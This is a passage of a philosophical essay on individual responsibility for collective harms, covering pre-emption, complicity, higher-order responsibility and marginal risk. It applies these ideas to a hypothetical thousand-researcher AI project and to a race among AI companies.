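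This constraint covers more cases than Kagan's appeal to expected differences, because it gives Tom a reason to stop even if he is certain that Robinson will drown anyway. But *Individual contributions to collective harm* raises three objections. First, the constraint still leaves some people out. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens for every 25 it sells, and everyone knows that it will sell 67 today. The last 17 buyers know that they won't trigger an order, so the constraint gives them no reason to stop, although buying factory-farmed meat might still seem wrong. Second, even a modest benefit might outweigh a small chance of being a cause.

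The third and most serious objection is that it is unclear why being one of the actual causes of a harm should matter if the harm would have been just as bad without that contribution. Barry and Øverland could answer that Tom changes exactly when Robinson dies, and perhaps shortens his life by a few minutes. But in a harm as large as climate change, the corresponding difference seems too small to matter. In the paper's example, Mary drives a gas-guzzling car through the desert for fun, which might at most make countless people very slightly thirstier during a drought.

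How much such a difference matters depends on how many people it affects, as it did for the Harmless Torturers. Suppose each extra researcher made the thousand-researcher project finish one hour sooner. If the catastrophe then happened, 8 billion people would each die an hour earlier because of her. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 800 million hours, or about 91,000 years of life. Someone whose contribution isn't needed for a catastrophe may therefore still affect when it happens. The standard version of the example leaves timing out, so an extra researcher's marginal difference there is still zero.

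### Making a harm more secure

The same puzzle arises for good outcomes. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, imagine two engineers at a nuclear power plant who independently notice a problem and press separate buttons at the same moment. Either button alone would have shut the reactor down safely, but if neither engineer had pressed, there would have been a nuclear disaster. Each engineer seems to have had a reason to press, even though the reactor's safety didn't depend on what that engineer did.

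Gunnemyr and Touborg use a principle called moral harmony to support the judgement that both engineers had a reason. According to this principle, if everyone involved does what they have reason to do, the result will be the best one they could have reached. They add that when people reach the best result but could have reached a worse one, at least one of them must have acted on a reason. The two engineers are in identical positions, so if one had a reason, both did.

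The principle is open to doubt. Parfit had already denied in 1988 that a theory about single acts must lead everyone to the best result. He could explain the engineers' choice by what each knew, since neither was sure that the other would press and so each had an excellent reason to do so. But Gunnemyr and Touborg want a reason that exists even given all the facts.

Each engineer's reason to press the button could be that doing so was a cause of the safe shutdown. This explanation doesn't extend to a researcher whose 999 colleagues all stay, because the project wouldn't fail if she left, so her leaving wouldn't cause it to fail. Gunnemyr and Touborg suggest that reasons depend on how *secure* an outcome is. They take the idea from Touborg's theory of causation, on which a cause must make its effect more secure. Roughly, a person has a reason to do whatever makes a good outcome more secure,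 even if she doesn't bring that outcome about.

In the thousand-researcher project, one can picture security as the number of people who would have to leave to change the outcome. When one researcher resigns, that number falls from 301 to 300, so the project continues but is slightly less secure. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, uses the same idea to argue that one leisure drive in a petrol car is among the causes of climate change, and that the driver has a reason not to take it.

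The reason exists only if the outcome might happen and might not. Gunnemyr calls the range of possibilities that count the "relevant possibility horizon", and uses it to explain why people disagree about such cases. Someone who treats the other 999 researchers' choices as fixed sees no way for the project to fail, and so no reason to leave, while someone who treats them as open sees that it could fail and that each departure brings failure closer. Gunnemyr thinks it is often more correct to treat the choices as open. But a defender of the inefficacy argument can insist that only what the others will really do is relevant, so much of the disagreement becomes one about which possibilities count.

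Gunnemyr and Touborg also leave aside how strong these reasons are. A researcher may learn from their account that she has a reason to leave, but not whether it outweighs her salary or even a trivial benefit. Calculating the expected difference her choice makes would give her a number to compare with the benefits of staying, although in this case the number is zero.

On Gunnemyr's related account of blame, a person is blameworthy for an outcome if and only if her poor quality of will, such as not caring enough about the outcome, was a cause of it. A researcher who stayed because the 10% risk didn't trouble her would be to blame for a catastrophe that followed, even though it would have happened without her. A researcher whose employer had convincingly lied to her would not be to blame, because nothing was wrong with her will.

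*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, extends the idea to harms that have no sharp threshold. In some of these cases there may be no fact about how many acts it takes to do harm, or about whether one more act plays any causal role, just as there may be no fact about which grain of sand makes a heap. Without a threshold, a person can't calculate her chance of crossing one. The paper argues that she still has a reason not to make the harm more secure, though other considerations can outweigh it. This might apply to a version of the project in which there was no exact number of researchers at which the system became dangerous.

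### Responsibility for a lack of responsibility

Some researchers in logic and computer science start from a much stricter idea of responsibility and ask who is responsible when nobody meets it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, count a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In their example, factories dump a pollutant into a river, where 15 kilograms will kill the fish. If factory A dumps 20 kilograms and factory B dumps 10, only A is responsible, because only A could have saved the fish by itself. If each dumps 10, both are responsible, since either could have kept the total below 15.

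If each factory has 20 kilograms and they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live. If the fish die, nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. The gap shrinks if A decides first and B can see what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible. If A dumps, the gap remains, because the fish will die whatever B does, and A could not have saved them without B's help.

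But A could have prevented the gap itself. If A had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible. They give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. An assigned reviewer who ignores the paper is responsible for the missing review. If the head of the committee never assigned a reviewer, no one is responsible for the missing review, and the head is responsible for that gap.

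When three such factories decide in turn, there can also be a gap in second-order responsibility, which takes third-order responsibility to close. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each decide once, in a known order, and the outcome is bad, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. But checking whether a lower order would be enough is hard. For order *d*, they prove that the problem is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which roughly means that each extra order moves it two levels up a standard scale of computational difficulty.

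An alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome, much as Parfit did in 1984. If A holds back and then B and C both dump, that group is B and C, and each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov prefer to single out B as second-order responsible, because if B had held back, C alone would have been responsible for the death of the fish.

The same definitions apply to the thousand-researcher project if the finished system is treated as the bad outcome. Suppose the researchers decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones chose, and all 1,000 decide to work. No researcher could have stopped the project alone, because her refusal would have been decisive only if 300 people before her had already refused, and nobody had. Closing this gap in responsibility takes 301 orders of responsibility, one for each refusal needed to stop the project. At that order,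 the first 700 people to decide are all responsible. The last 300 did the same work with the same knowledge, but they are not responsible at any order, because even if one of them and everyone after her had refused, there would have been fewer than 301 refusals.

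## Does it matter that someone else would have done the work?

The spare researchers in the thousand-researcher project are already at work, but a company can also hire a substitute for anyone who leaves. Suppose exactly 700 people are working, so each is pivotal. If one resigns and an equally good researcher starts the next morning, the project still has 700 people and is just as dangerous. This is pre-emption, and the next applicant is in the position of the chemist the cigarette company didn't hire.

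The standard example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously.

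George's refusal would probably speed up the research and leave his family struggling. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, seem committed to saying he should take the job. Williams thought they would even have to find this obvious, while many other people would wonder whether it could be right at all.

### A large effect that makes no difference

A pint of water shared among 10,000 men may seem too little to matter, but George's research could have a large effect on the weapons. Venkatesh (2023) explains in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that George's taking the job makes no difference only because the other chemist's research would have an equal effect, setting aside that chemist's extra zeal. So the arguments for counting tiny effects, even if we accept them all, give us no objection to George's taking the job.

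Expected difference doesn't give us an objection either. Like chicken farming, the research has a threshold, since it goes ahead if somebody takes the job. But someone else will certainly take it if George doesn't, so his acceptance doesn't make the research any more likely, and his expected difference is zero however terrible the weapons are.

This result depends on her replacement being certain. If exactly 700 researchers are working and the company is 99.9% likely to replace one who leaves, her resignation prevents 0.1% of 800 million expected deaths, or 800,000. Venkatesh accepts that George's rival might refuse the job too, but points out that other possibilities, such as a more dangerous rival, could cancel this out. In the project, if the replacement were careless enough to raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to just over 10.01%, the resignation would do as much expected harm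 as good. Hardly anyone could estimate a colleague's carelessness that precisely.

Replacement can also be partial. Some governments limit carbon emissions by requiring firms to hold permits. If one person buys fewer carbon-intensive products, the firms that make them need fewer permits, and other firms can buy the spare permits and emit the carbon instead. But not every emission needs a permit, so Venkatesh expects that cutting one's own emissions by a tonne probably cuts the total, but by less than a tonne.

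### Another applicant, another company, another country

People who say "someone else would have done it" may mean that another applicant would take the post, that another company would take the lead, or that another country would. These claims need different evidence. To find out whether a company could replace a researcher, one could check how many qualified people apply and how long similar posts stay empty. But the number of applicants doesn't show whether a rival company has the money and computers to build the same system, or how far behind it is. Similarly, a close race between two companies in one country is little evidence of what a foreign government would do if both stopped.

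Economists can sometimes test the claim about companies. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, gives the example of a rich warlord who arms child soldiers. The number of weapons he buys depends on his strategy and how many children he can find, and hardly at all on the price. If one dealer refuses to sell to him, the price may rise slightly, but he will cut his personal spending and buy just as many weapons from other dealers. If he would instead buy fewer at the higher price, the dealer's excuse that someone else would have sold him the weapons would be partly false.

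Competition can have the same effect without any single buyer. Venkatesh cites the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, in which firms have thin profit margins and face heavy pressure to keep costs low. A manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose its orders to a harsher rival, and workers as a group would be no better off.

Governments use the excuse too. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", mentions people who defended British arms sales to South Africa with it. He was wary of the excuse because it seems to cover almost anything, even working as a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, jobs that somebody will always take. But he also thought that a country would be foolish to ignore what others will do, since it might be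 destroyed if it disarmed alone.

The three kinds of replacement also back one another up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exactly 700 researchers are working, one resigns, and the company has a 90% chance of replacing her. If it fails, there is an 80% chance that another company in the same country builds the system. If none does, there is a 50% chance that another country builds it. The chance that her resignation keeps the system from ever existing is then 10% × 20% × 50%, or 1%. That still prevents 8 million expected deaths, so her expected difference may not be negligible even if we are fairly confident about each replacement.

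### What changes when someone else does the work

Two people rarely do a job in the same way. If the company hired the best applicant, her replacement is presumably less able, which may slow the project but may also mean that a dangerous fault is overlooked. Whether it is better for a talented person to leave therefore depends partly on her work. Her departure may delay the danger if she is an engineer, but increase it if she is a safety tester.

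Her resignation can also affect the work her replacement leaves. If he leaves a similar project at another company, her resignation slows that project down. If he leaves a laboratory developing a vaccine, the vaccine may be late. Glover adds that a scientist who turns down weapons research on principle can look for the most useful project he is able to do, whereas the other applicants are probably not choosing their jobs by social usefulness. It may therefore be better for another applicant to make the weapons while the scientist does something else, even if the weapons turn out the same.

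Glover also considers how a refusal affects other people. A respected scientist who takes the job makes weapons research more respectable among his colleagues. If he refuses it on moral grounds, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job, the applicant who loses it to him will probably just complain that there are too few jobs. Refusals can also spread in what Glover calls a spiral. One researcher's resignation might encourage a second, and two might encourage a third, as when people sell a currency because they see others selling it.

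George could take the job and do it badly. Some environmentalists buy carbon permits and never use them, so that nobody else can. A scientist who did as little work as he could without being fired would similarly keep the job from someone else. Glover thinks this could be justified in principle but warns that it requires constant lying, which is hard to confine to one part of a person's life. The scientist may also come to despise himself, even if he still believes his reasons were good.

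None of these effects is guaranteed. Glover imagines a scientist whom nobody looks up to, with a large family and almost no chance of other work. For him, the side effects might favour taking the job. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't settle the matter either. The philosopher David Lyons argued that a utilitarian who asks this has to describe the act fully, which here includes the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if the scientist refused. If everybody in that position accepted, the research would go ahead just as it would have anyway.

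### Nine hours each

Even if another company would build an equally dangerous system, it might take longer. If it took a year longer, the thousand-researcher project would leave the chance of catastrophe at 10% but make any catastrophe happen a year earlier. For 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 800 million years of life.

Glover thinks that when a harm is a matter of degree, each contributor should count as having caused a fraction of it. For example, someone who leaves a heater on during an electricity shortage might make a power cut last a hundredth of a second longer for everyone. If such fractions didn't count, we would have to say that bandits who each took one bean from every villager's bowl did no harm, just as we would have to say that the new buttons make the Harmless Torturers' acts harmless.

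If the year divides evenly in this way, each of the 1,000 researchers brings the catastrophe forward by about nine hours. With 8 billion people and a 10% chance of catastrophe, each researcher causes an expected loss of 800,000 person-years, or 20,000 lives if people have 40 years left to live on average.

A replacement would reduce this number but might not bring it to zero. Suppose the project takes two years and the company needs a month to fill the researcher's post. If the work she would have done that month is lost, her resignation delays the catastrophe by about 22 minutes. That delay adds about 33,000 expected person-years of life, equivalent to roughly 830 lives. If her colleagues have enough spare time to do her work until the replacement arrives, her resignation causes no delay.

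The calculation counts only the extra year that people would live, but they might also use that year to make the technology safer. If the later system had a 9% chance of killing everyone instead of 10%, the delay would prevent 80 million expected deaths, or 80,000 for each researcher, which is four times as many lives as the postponement alone is worth. But if the other company were less careful and its system had an 11% chance of killing everyone, the thousand researchers would save the same number of people by finishing first. So the most important fact about a replacement may be how careful it is, and people in a race have a motive to believe that their rivals are less careful than they are.

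### George's integrity

Some philosophers accept that George would make no difference and still think he may refuse. Williams traced the utilitarian answer to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On this doctrine, if George refuses the job, he is responsible for whatever his zealous rival then does. Williams thought the doctrine leaves out an idea he connected with integrity, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

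Williams argues that someone in George's position experiences his revulsion as an expression of his judgement that the work is wrong, not just as an unpleasant feeling like a headache. A utilitarian might call George squeamish and say he should count his discomfort as one bad consequence among others. But if George does that, Williams argues, he has already adopted the utilitarian view and lost touch with part of what makes him a moral person.

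Glover calls a similar idea the Solzhenitsyn principle. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in something bad. He also doubts that we lose our integrity whenever we overrule a moral feeling. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and he is right to ignore the feeling. Glover thinks we tend to confuse judging acts with judging people, so we admire someone's refusal to take part and conclude too quickly that refusing was right.

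The objection about clean hands is strong if George's refusal would give the laboratory a more dangerous chemist. It is much weaker if his rival would do the same work, because then his refusal would leave the weapons' victims no worse off and would mostly harm him and his family. An AI researcher whose replacement would be just as careful could likewise refuse on grounds of integrity without making anyone less safe. But this reason depends on her own convictions, so a colleague who sees nothing wrong with the project doesn't have the same reason to leave.

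### Being ready to stop if others would

Pinkert looks for the fault in what people would have done if others had acted differently. In his example, Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 workers, and 100 people downstream make their living by fishing. Either factory's waste alone would kill all the fish. If only one owner produced cleanly, the higher costs would put that owner out of business. The table gives the number of people who keep their livelihoods.

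| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann produces cleanly | 300 | 100 |
| Ann pollutes | 100 | 200 |

Both owners pollute, and each knows that the other would pollute regardless. If Ann changed her mind, she would ruin her own workers without saving any fish. Her decision to pollute is right if judged only by its results, and so is Ben's. Yet together they could have had 300 livelihoods instead of 200, and Pinkert thinks there must be something wrong with at least one of the owners.

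Pinkert answers that people must not only choose the best act given what others will do, but also be disposed to choose the best act if others behaved differently. Ann doesn't have to close her factory when that would achieve nothing, but she has to be someone who would produce cleanly if Ben did. She isn't, so she doesn't care about the fishing community as she should, and neither does Ben. Pinkert proves that whenever a group of any size needlessly falls short of its best result, at least one person in it fails this requirement, provided everyone knows the relevant facts and would still know them if others acted differently.

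In the thousand-researcher project, a researcher who meets this requirement may stay while all her colleagues do, but she must be ready to leave if 300 of them left. She could show this by signing a pledge to resign once 300 others had signed. George would meet the requirement if he were willing to refuse the job whenever his rival would refuse it too. If only the rival is determined to make weapons, only the rival is at fault. So under this requirement, somebody can be at fault for a joint harm even if the person who does the work is not.

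One difficulty is that people often have to decide at the same time. If Ann finds out only afterwards what Ben is actually doing, she can't respond to it, and Pinkert accepts that in such cases the requirement has to depend on what she expects him to do.

In *The Difference We Make*, Forcehimes and Semrau (2015) argue that his two demands can conflict. They imagine a man who will kill twenty children unless you kill one of them yourself. Killing the child has the best result, but to do it you might have to harden yourself so much that you would act badly in many other situations. They also ask how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. If Ann chose to become stubborn, that earlier choice might have been wrong under an ordinary theory about acts. She can't excuse it by pointing to Ben's stubbornness if his only excuse is her stubbornness.

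The point about conflicting demands does count against Pinkert's view, but the question about Ann's past doesn't seem to remove his problem. Ann and Ben might have become stubborn at the same time. Neither would then have improved anything by staying flexible, so the puzzle about the factories would arise again about their becoming stubborn. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) defends a different kind of consequentialism for groups. He argues that in many cases it can guarantee the best joint result if everybody acts rightly, that in some others no such guarantee is possible, and that consequentialists can accept this.

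### The dispute over marginal risk

An AI company can use George's argument to defend itself, saying that its rivals are building dangerous systems anyway, so people should judge it by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what would exist without it. It may also claim to be more careful than its rivals, and if it is, its marginal risk could be negative.

Suppose each company in a race has an independent 50% chance of building a very capable system, and the first such system has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, it prevents any later system from doing so.

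| Companies | Chance of catastrophe | Added by any one of them | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 points | 400 million |
| 2 | 7.5% | 2.5 points | 200 million |
| 3 | 8.75% | 1.25 points | 100 million |
| 10 | 9.99% | 0.01 points | 780,000 |

If ten companies are in the race, each can truthfully say that it adds only about a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk. These additions sum to about 0.1 points, but the companies together create a risk a hundred times as large. Critics object that judging each company by the risk it adds lets every participant justify an outcome that all of them reject. Each company might sincerely wish that nobody were in the race and still find its own part acceptable.

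Companies can also meet the standard by moving in small steps, because each step becomes part of the existing danger by the time people judge the next one. If each company may add 0.1 points to that danger, and ten of them do so every month, the total rises by one point a month.

A company's marginal risk depends on how the dangers combine. If two laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of leaking a deadly virus, the second adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk, so the first one's carelessness hardly excuses the second. AI systems built with similar technology might instead be all safe or all dangerous, in which case one more company would add less risk. But a new competitor may also make the others hurry, and that effect should be counted too. If each company is hurrying only because the others are, they are in the same position as Ann and Ben, and under Pinkert's requirement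 each would have to be ready to slow down if the rest did.

The defenders of marginal risk are right that a company that can control only its own behaviour should want to know what its leaving would change, which it can't learn from the total risk. If it is the most careful of the ten, its leaving might make matters worse. But the standard becomes a problem when everyone adopts it openly. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, describes the worry that people would use bad arguments of this kind to rationalize terrible behaviour. Part of Glover's reply is that a moral view can consistently require its followers to keep it secret, but this doesn't help an industry that wants regulators and the public to accept its standard.

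Venkatesh suspects that the solution to cases like these may have to be political and collective. Unlike any single company, a government that can stop all ten can reduce the chance of catastrophe from 9.99% to zero. The marginal risk of allowing the race is therefore the total risk, unless companies in another country would run the race instead.

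## Can each participant answer for the whole, or only the group?

A government or the company that runs a dangerous project can stop it, but one researcher usually can't. That might mean only the government or the company is responsible for what the project does. Or each researcher might be responsible for all of it, because she chose to join.

Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, defends a version of the second answer. He opens one chapter with a bank robbery. The robbers hire a driver who knows he is helping with a robbery but not that the target is a bank, and they buy a shotgun from a dealer who neglects to check the customer's police record. During the robbery somebody kills a guard. People will say that "they" killed him, and Kutz asks who "they" are.

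His test is whether a person acted with a *participatory intention*, an intention to do their part in a joint project. The driver seems to pass, since he drove to help the robbery succeed. The dealer only wanted to sell a gun, so he wasn't a participant, although he may still be to blame for his carelessness.

### The Dresden bombing crews

Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which he regards as inhumane and militarily useless. The historian Knapp puts the death toll at 25,000, while Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, puts it at about 35,000. Eight thousand men flew in 1,000 planes. If any one plane had stayed at home, just as many people would have died, so every crewman could truthfully tell the survivors that he made no difference.

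On the share-of-the-total view, each crewman would answer for three or four deaths. Kutz instead proposes the *complicity principle*, on which anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the group does together, regardless of how much difference he made. By this principle, each crewman is accountable for the entire firestorm.

Kutz calls a person "accountable" when other people have good reason to respond to that person in some way, which need not be punishment. Levine thinks that nobody should accuse the crewmen of homicide, but that they, unlike a man who spent the war at home in Iowa, owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany.

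The principle can even make people accountable when they did nothing wrong. Suppose two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it. The friend who fetched the drinks is blameless, but it was her picnic too, and Kutz thinks she may owe the gardener an apology or some compensation. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a later chapter of the book, Kutz (2000) treats participation as only the threshold of accountability. What a participant owes also depends on her position in the group and on whether a victim or an onlooker is responding to her.

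Kutz concludes from Dresden that the link between a participant and a harm need not be causal, but the example doesn't require that conclusion. Under the NESS test, every crewman whose bombs fed the firestorm was one of its causes, even though the city would have burned without him. A clearer case would be a crew that turned back over the North Sea with its bombs after an engine failed. They caused none of the deaths, but they had set out to do their part, so Kutz's principle seems to cover them.

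Other philosophers draw the boundary elsewhere. Lawson (2013) widens the principle so that people are to blame if they knowingly take part in a collective harm. The legal philosopher Gardner keeps the causal link and argues that accomplices make a difference through the people they help. The getaway driver, for example, might make the robbers willing to enter the bank.

### Full responsibility without sole responsibility

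Kutz may seem to count the same deaths many times, since 8,000 men who each answer for 25,000 deaths would answer for 200 million in total. In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that this kind of worry treats responsibility as a pie, with each additional person leaving a smaller slice for everyone else. He denied that anyone's responsibility shrinks merely because other people are responsible too, so all 8,000 men can be responsible for the same deaths.

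Zimmerman applied this even to a victim so tough that it takes two bullets to kill him. A gunman always depends on other conditions, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without body armour. Zimmerman saw no reason why it should matter if one of those conditions is another person's shot.

This is less convincing than his general point, because each bullet did only part of the killing, so each gunman might be less responsible than a lone killer. Any reduction would come from his smaller contribution to the death, not from the other gunman's guilt. The first gunman would have contributed just as much if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off when it fell from a shelf.

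The thousand researchers resemble the men who shot the tough victim, because none of them could build the system without 699 others. Someone could agree with Zimmerman about the pie and still think each researcher's responsibility is small because her contribution is small.

A person can also be fully responsible without being the only one. A chief executive who takes full responsibility for releasing the system may be telling the truth, but that doesn't clear the people who built it.

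Full responsibility needn't mean equal blame either, because blame also depends on what each person knew, how freely she acted and what she owed to the people at risk. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from ten people and towards one is responsible for that one death, but may deserve praise for the decision. (Where the law makes each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss, the victim can still collect it only once.)

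### Blaming only the group

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong came close to the opposite view in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He asked whether it is wrong to drive a car that burns a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday just for fun, and found no defensible principle that forbids it. One drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change. He thought that governments have a duty to prevent the harm and that individuals should press them to do so, but that a person can do this and still drive for fun.

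But Sinnott-Armstrong didn't excuse everyone whose help isn't needed. Suppose a passenger is locked in a car that three people could push off a cliff, and five are already pushing. He argued that a sixth person who joins them is a cause of the harm, because she intends it and her act is unusual. An AI researcher falls somewhere between the sixth pusher and the Sunday driver. She doesn't intend anyone's death, but building a system that might kill everyone is much more unusual than going for a drive.

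In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) also puts political action first. Kahn argues that when many uncoordinated acts add up to a serious harm, people's main duty is to help create bodies that can govern such acts reliably and fairly. But if the harm may come before those bodies exist, Kahn thinks people also have a duty to hold back, provided that doing so could help to prevent it. A researcher who expected her company to finish the system before any law could stop it might therefore have to do more than campaign for a law. Kahn's argument fits the race between ten companies better than the staff of a single company, because it concerns people who have no joint intention and no shared way of making decisions.

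A company has a way of making decisions, so some philosophers think it can be responsible as an agent in its own right. Philip Pettit discussed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in March 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people, and an inquiry found failures throughout the company. Yet manslaughter charges against seven employees failed. Communication within the company was so poor that prosecutors couldn't prove the employees knew that other ships had sailed with their doors open. The case can make it seem that the company was responsible for the deaths even if no employee was.

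The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* says that some critics of views like this doubt that a group can be a moral agent apart from its members, while others think it unfair to hold people responsible collectively. The ferry case also doesn't prove that every individual was innocent. Somebody may have been responsible for setting up such poor procedures, just as a drunk driver is responsible for having chosen to drink. And if responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided up, a company's guilt doesn't reduce the guilt of its employees.

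The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). He preferred to ask whether each official had contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than blame only the group or only the person at the top. A minister may know little about what her department does, and blaming the whole department would treat an official who objected to a policy like one who lied to defend it.

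*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes four levels at which Helen Nissenbaum, in 1996, found the problem in computing. No one person in a company makes every decision about a program. Separate teams write its parts, it depends on other people's software, and a fault may lie in the hardware.

Nissenbaum co-wrote the 2022 paper, which extends her argument to machine learning. One team may choose the data, another train the model and a third monitor it after release. They may also start from another company's model. A bias in the data can get worse at a later stage, so it may be hard to say whose mistake harmed somebody. Cooper and colleagues still think engineers can find ways to trace such harms.

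Better records would help an inquiry find out who did what, but they wouldn't settle the dispute about the thousand-researcher project. We already know what everyone in that project did, and we still disagree about what each person is responsible for.

### If taking part changes nothing, why does it matter?

The picnic suggests an objection to Kutz that Nefsky develops in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. The friend at the car was accountable for the flowers but had done nothing wrong. Nefsky asks why the same isn't true of anyone whose participation makes no difference. Kutz could reply that the friend had no reason to expect the damage, whereas a bomber knows what his group is about to do. But the bomber also knows that staying at home would save nobody. He may accept that he will have something to regret and still ask why that makes it wrong to take part.

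Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, turns the objection into a dilemma using Parfit's case of the thirsty men, in which each helper can pour a pint of water into a cart for them. Kutz would tell a helper to pour in her pint because she would then be doing her part in relieving the men's thirst. But if her pint doesn't help them, it is hard to see how pouring it counts as doing her part. If it counts because it expresses concern, she could keep the water and hold up a sympathetic banner instead. So Kutz's reason either assumes that the pint helps or isn't specifically a reason to give water.

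In her earlier paper, Nefsky makes a similar objection to Garrett Cullity's appeal to fairness. Cullity thinks it is unfair to leave others to fulfil a shared obligation, but Nefsky doubts that keeping back a pint that would make no difference leaves them with anything more to do.

The dilemma seems less serious for someone who wants to avoid taking part in a harm. A researcher can't leave the project by holding up a banner at her desk. But she might keep writing the same code and tell herself that she now does it only for the salary. If participation depends entirely on her intention, it is unclear why that wouldn't be enough to end her participation.

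Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren avoid this problem by not requiring the intention. In their account, which Nefsky discusses, a person takes part by adding to whatever builds up to the outcome, such as the water in the cart or the greenhouse gases in the air. Nefsky replies that adding to something isn't always worth doing. Her example is a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. Two starving hikers need one bar each, and the machine already contains ten dollars. Another dollar would add to the money but would not buy any more food.

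Wieland and van Oeveren also count participation in groups that are merely possible. Nefsky objects that this would give her a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because people would die in the crush if the whole city walked down it at once.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. The act must not be superfluous, which means that two things must be possible when the person acts:

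1. The outcome fails to occur, at least partly because too few people act in this way.
2. The outcome occurs, at least partly because enough people do.

If nobody knows yet whether the cart will get enough water, each pint is progress towards relieving the men's thirst. But if a tanker is certain to top up the cart before it leaves, a pint may be among the causes of the men's relief, but it doesn't help, because their relief was already guaranteed.

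If a researcher could stop the project only by leaving with 300 others, and at least 700 colleagues are certain to stay, she can't help stop it by leaving, so she has no reason of that kind to leave. The expected difference she would make is also zero, so both methods give the same answer. They give different answers when the outcome is uncertain but her choice alone can't change it.

Suppose 599 of her colleagues are certain to stay, and the other 400 are equally likely to all stay or all leave. Then either 999 or 599 colleagues will stay. She would be pivotal only if exactly 699 stayed, so her expected difference is zero. But it is still uncertain whether enough people will leave to stop the project, so by Nefsky's two conditions her leaving could help to stop it.

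Nefsky thinks a reason to help is stronger if more is at stake, if the person's contribution is larger, and if the chances of the outcome are closer to 50–50. In this example the stakes are enormous and the chances are exactly even, so the researcher seems to have a substantial reason to leave. A sceptic would point out that if the 400 leave, they stop the project without her, and if they stay, her leaving achieves nothing.

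Nefsky could answer that leaving is real progress, since it makes the project less secure in Gunnemyr and Touborg's sense. But the researcher knows that this progress won't save anyone, whatever the 400 do. She could ask Nefsky, as Nefsky asked Kutz, why it matters to be one of the people who stopped the project if the others would have stopped it anyway.

Reasons to help can also be very weak. Nefsky criticises appeals to expected differences because a chance of doing a tiny amount of good might not outweigh a small pleasure, such as drinking one's own water. But if a law is much more likely than resignations to stop the project, a researcher's reason to help by resigning may be just as easy to outweigh. One could insist that helping always matters a great deal, however small the contribution, but a defender of expected differences could equally insist that any chance of making the difference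 matters a great deal.

Another difficulty is deciding which acts count as acting "in this way". Someone who pours nine-tenths of her pint into the cart is surely doing the same kind of thing as someone who pours all of it. But if we describe the act as adding any water at all, it is harder to say why a single molecule wouldn't count. In a company, where people contribute in many different ways, whether a cleaner counts as helping to build the system could depend on how we describe the acts.

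### Who takes part in the project?

Suppose the thousand-researcher project also has a safety researcher, a cleaner, an investor and paying users, and that all of them know about the 10% risk. Kutz's test and the NESS test include different people.

| Person | Intends to do their part in building the system? | Is a cause of the catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Yes | Yes |
| Safety researcher | Yes, if she works to get it released | Yes, if the release needed her work |
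| Cleaner | Probably not | Yes, if the staff needed her work |
| Investor | Yes, if he invests to support it | Yes, if the project needed his kind of funding and used his money |
| Paying user | No | Yes, if the project needed users' money and used hers |

The researcher wants to build a useful system and hopes that nobody dies. She is still a participant in Kutz's sense, because he holds participants accountable for the consequences of their joint project, including unintended ones. But her hopes affect how much blame she deserves, since knowingly risking people's lives is different from setting out to kill them.

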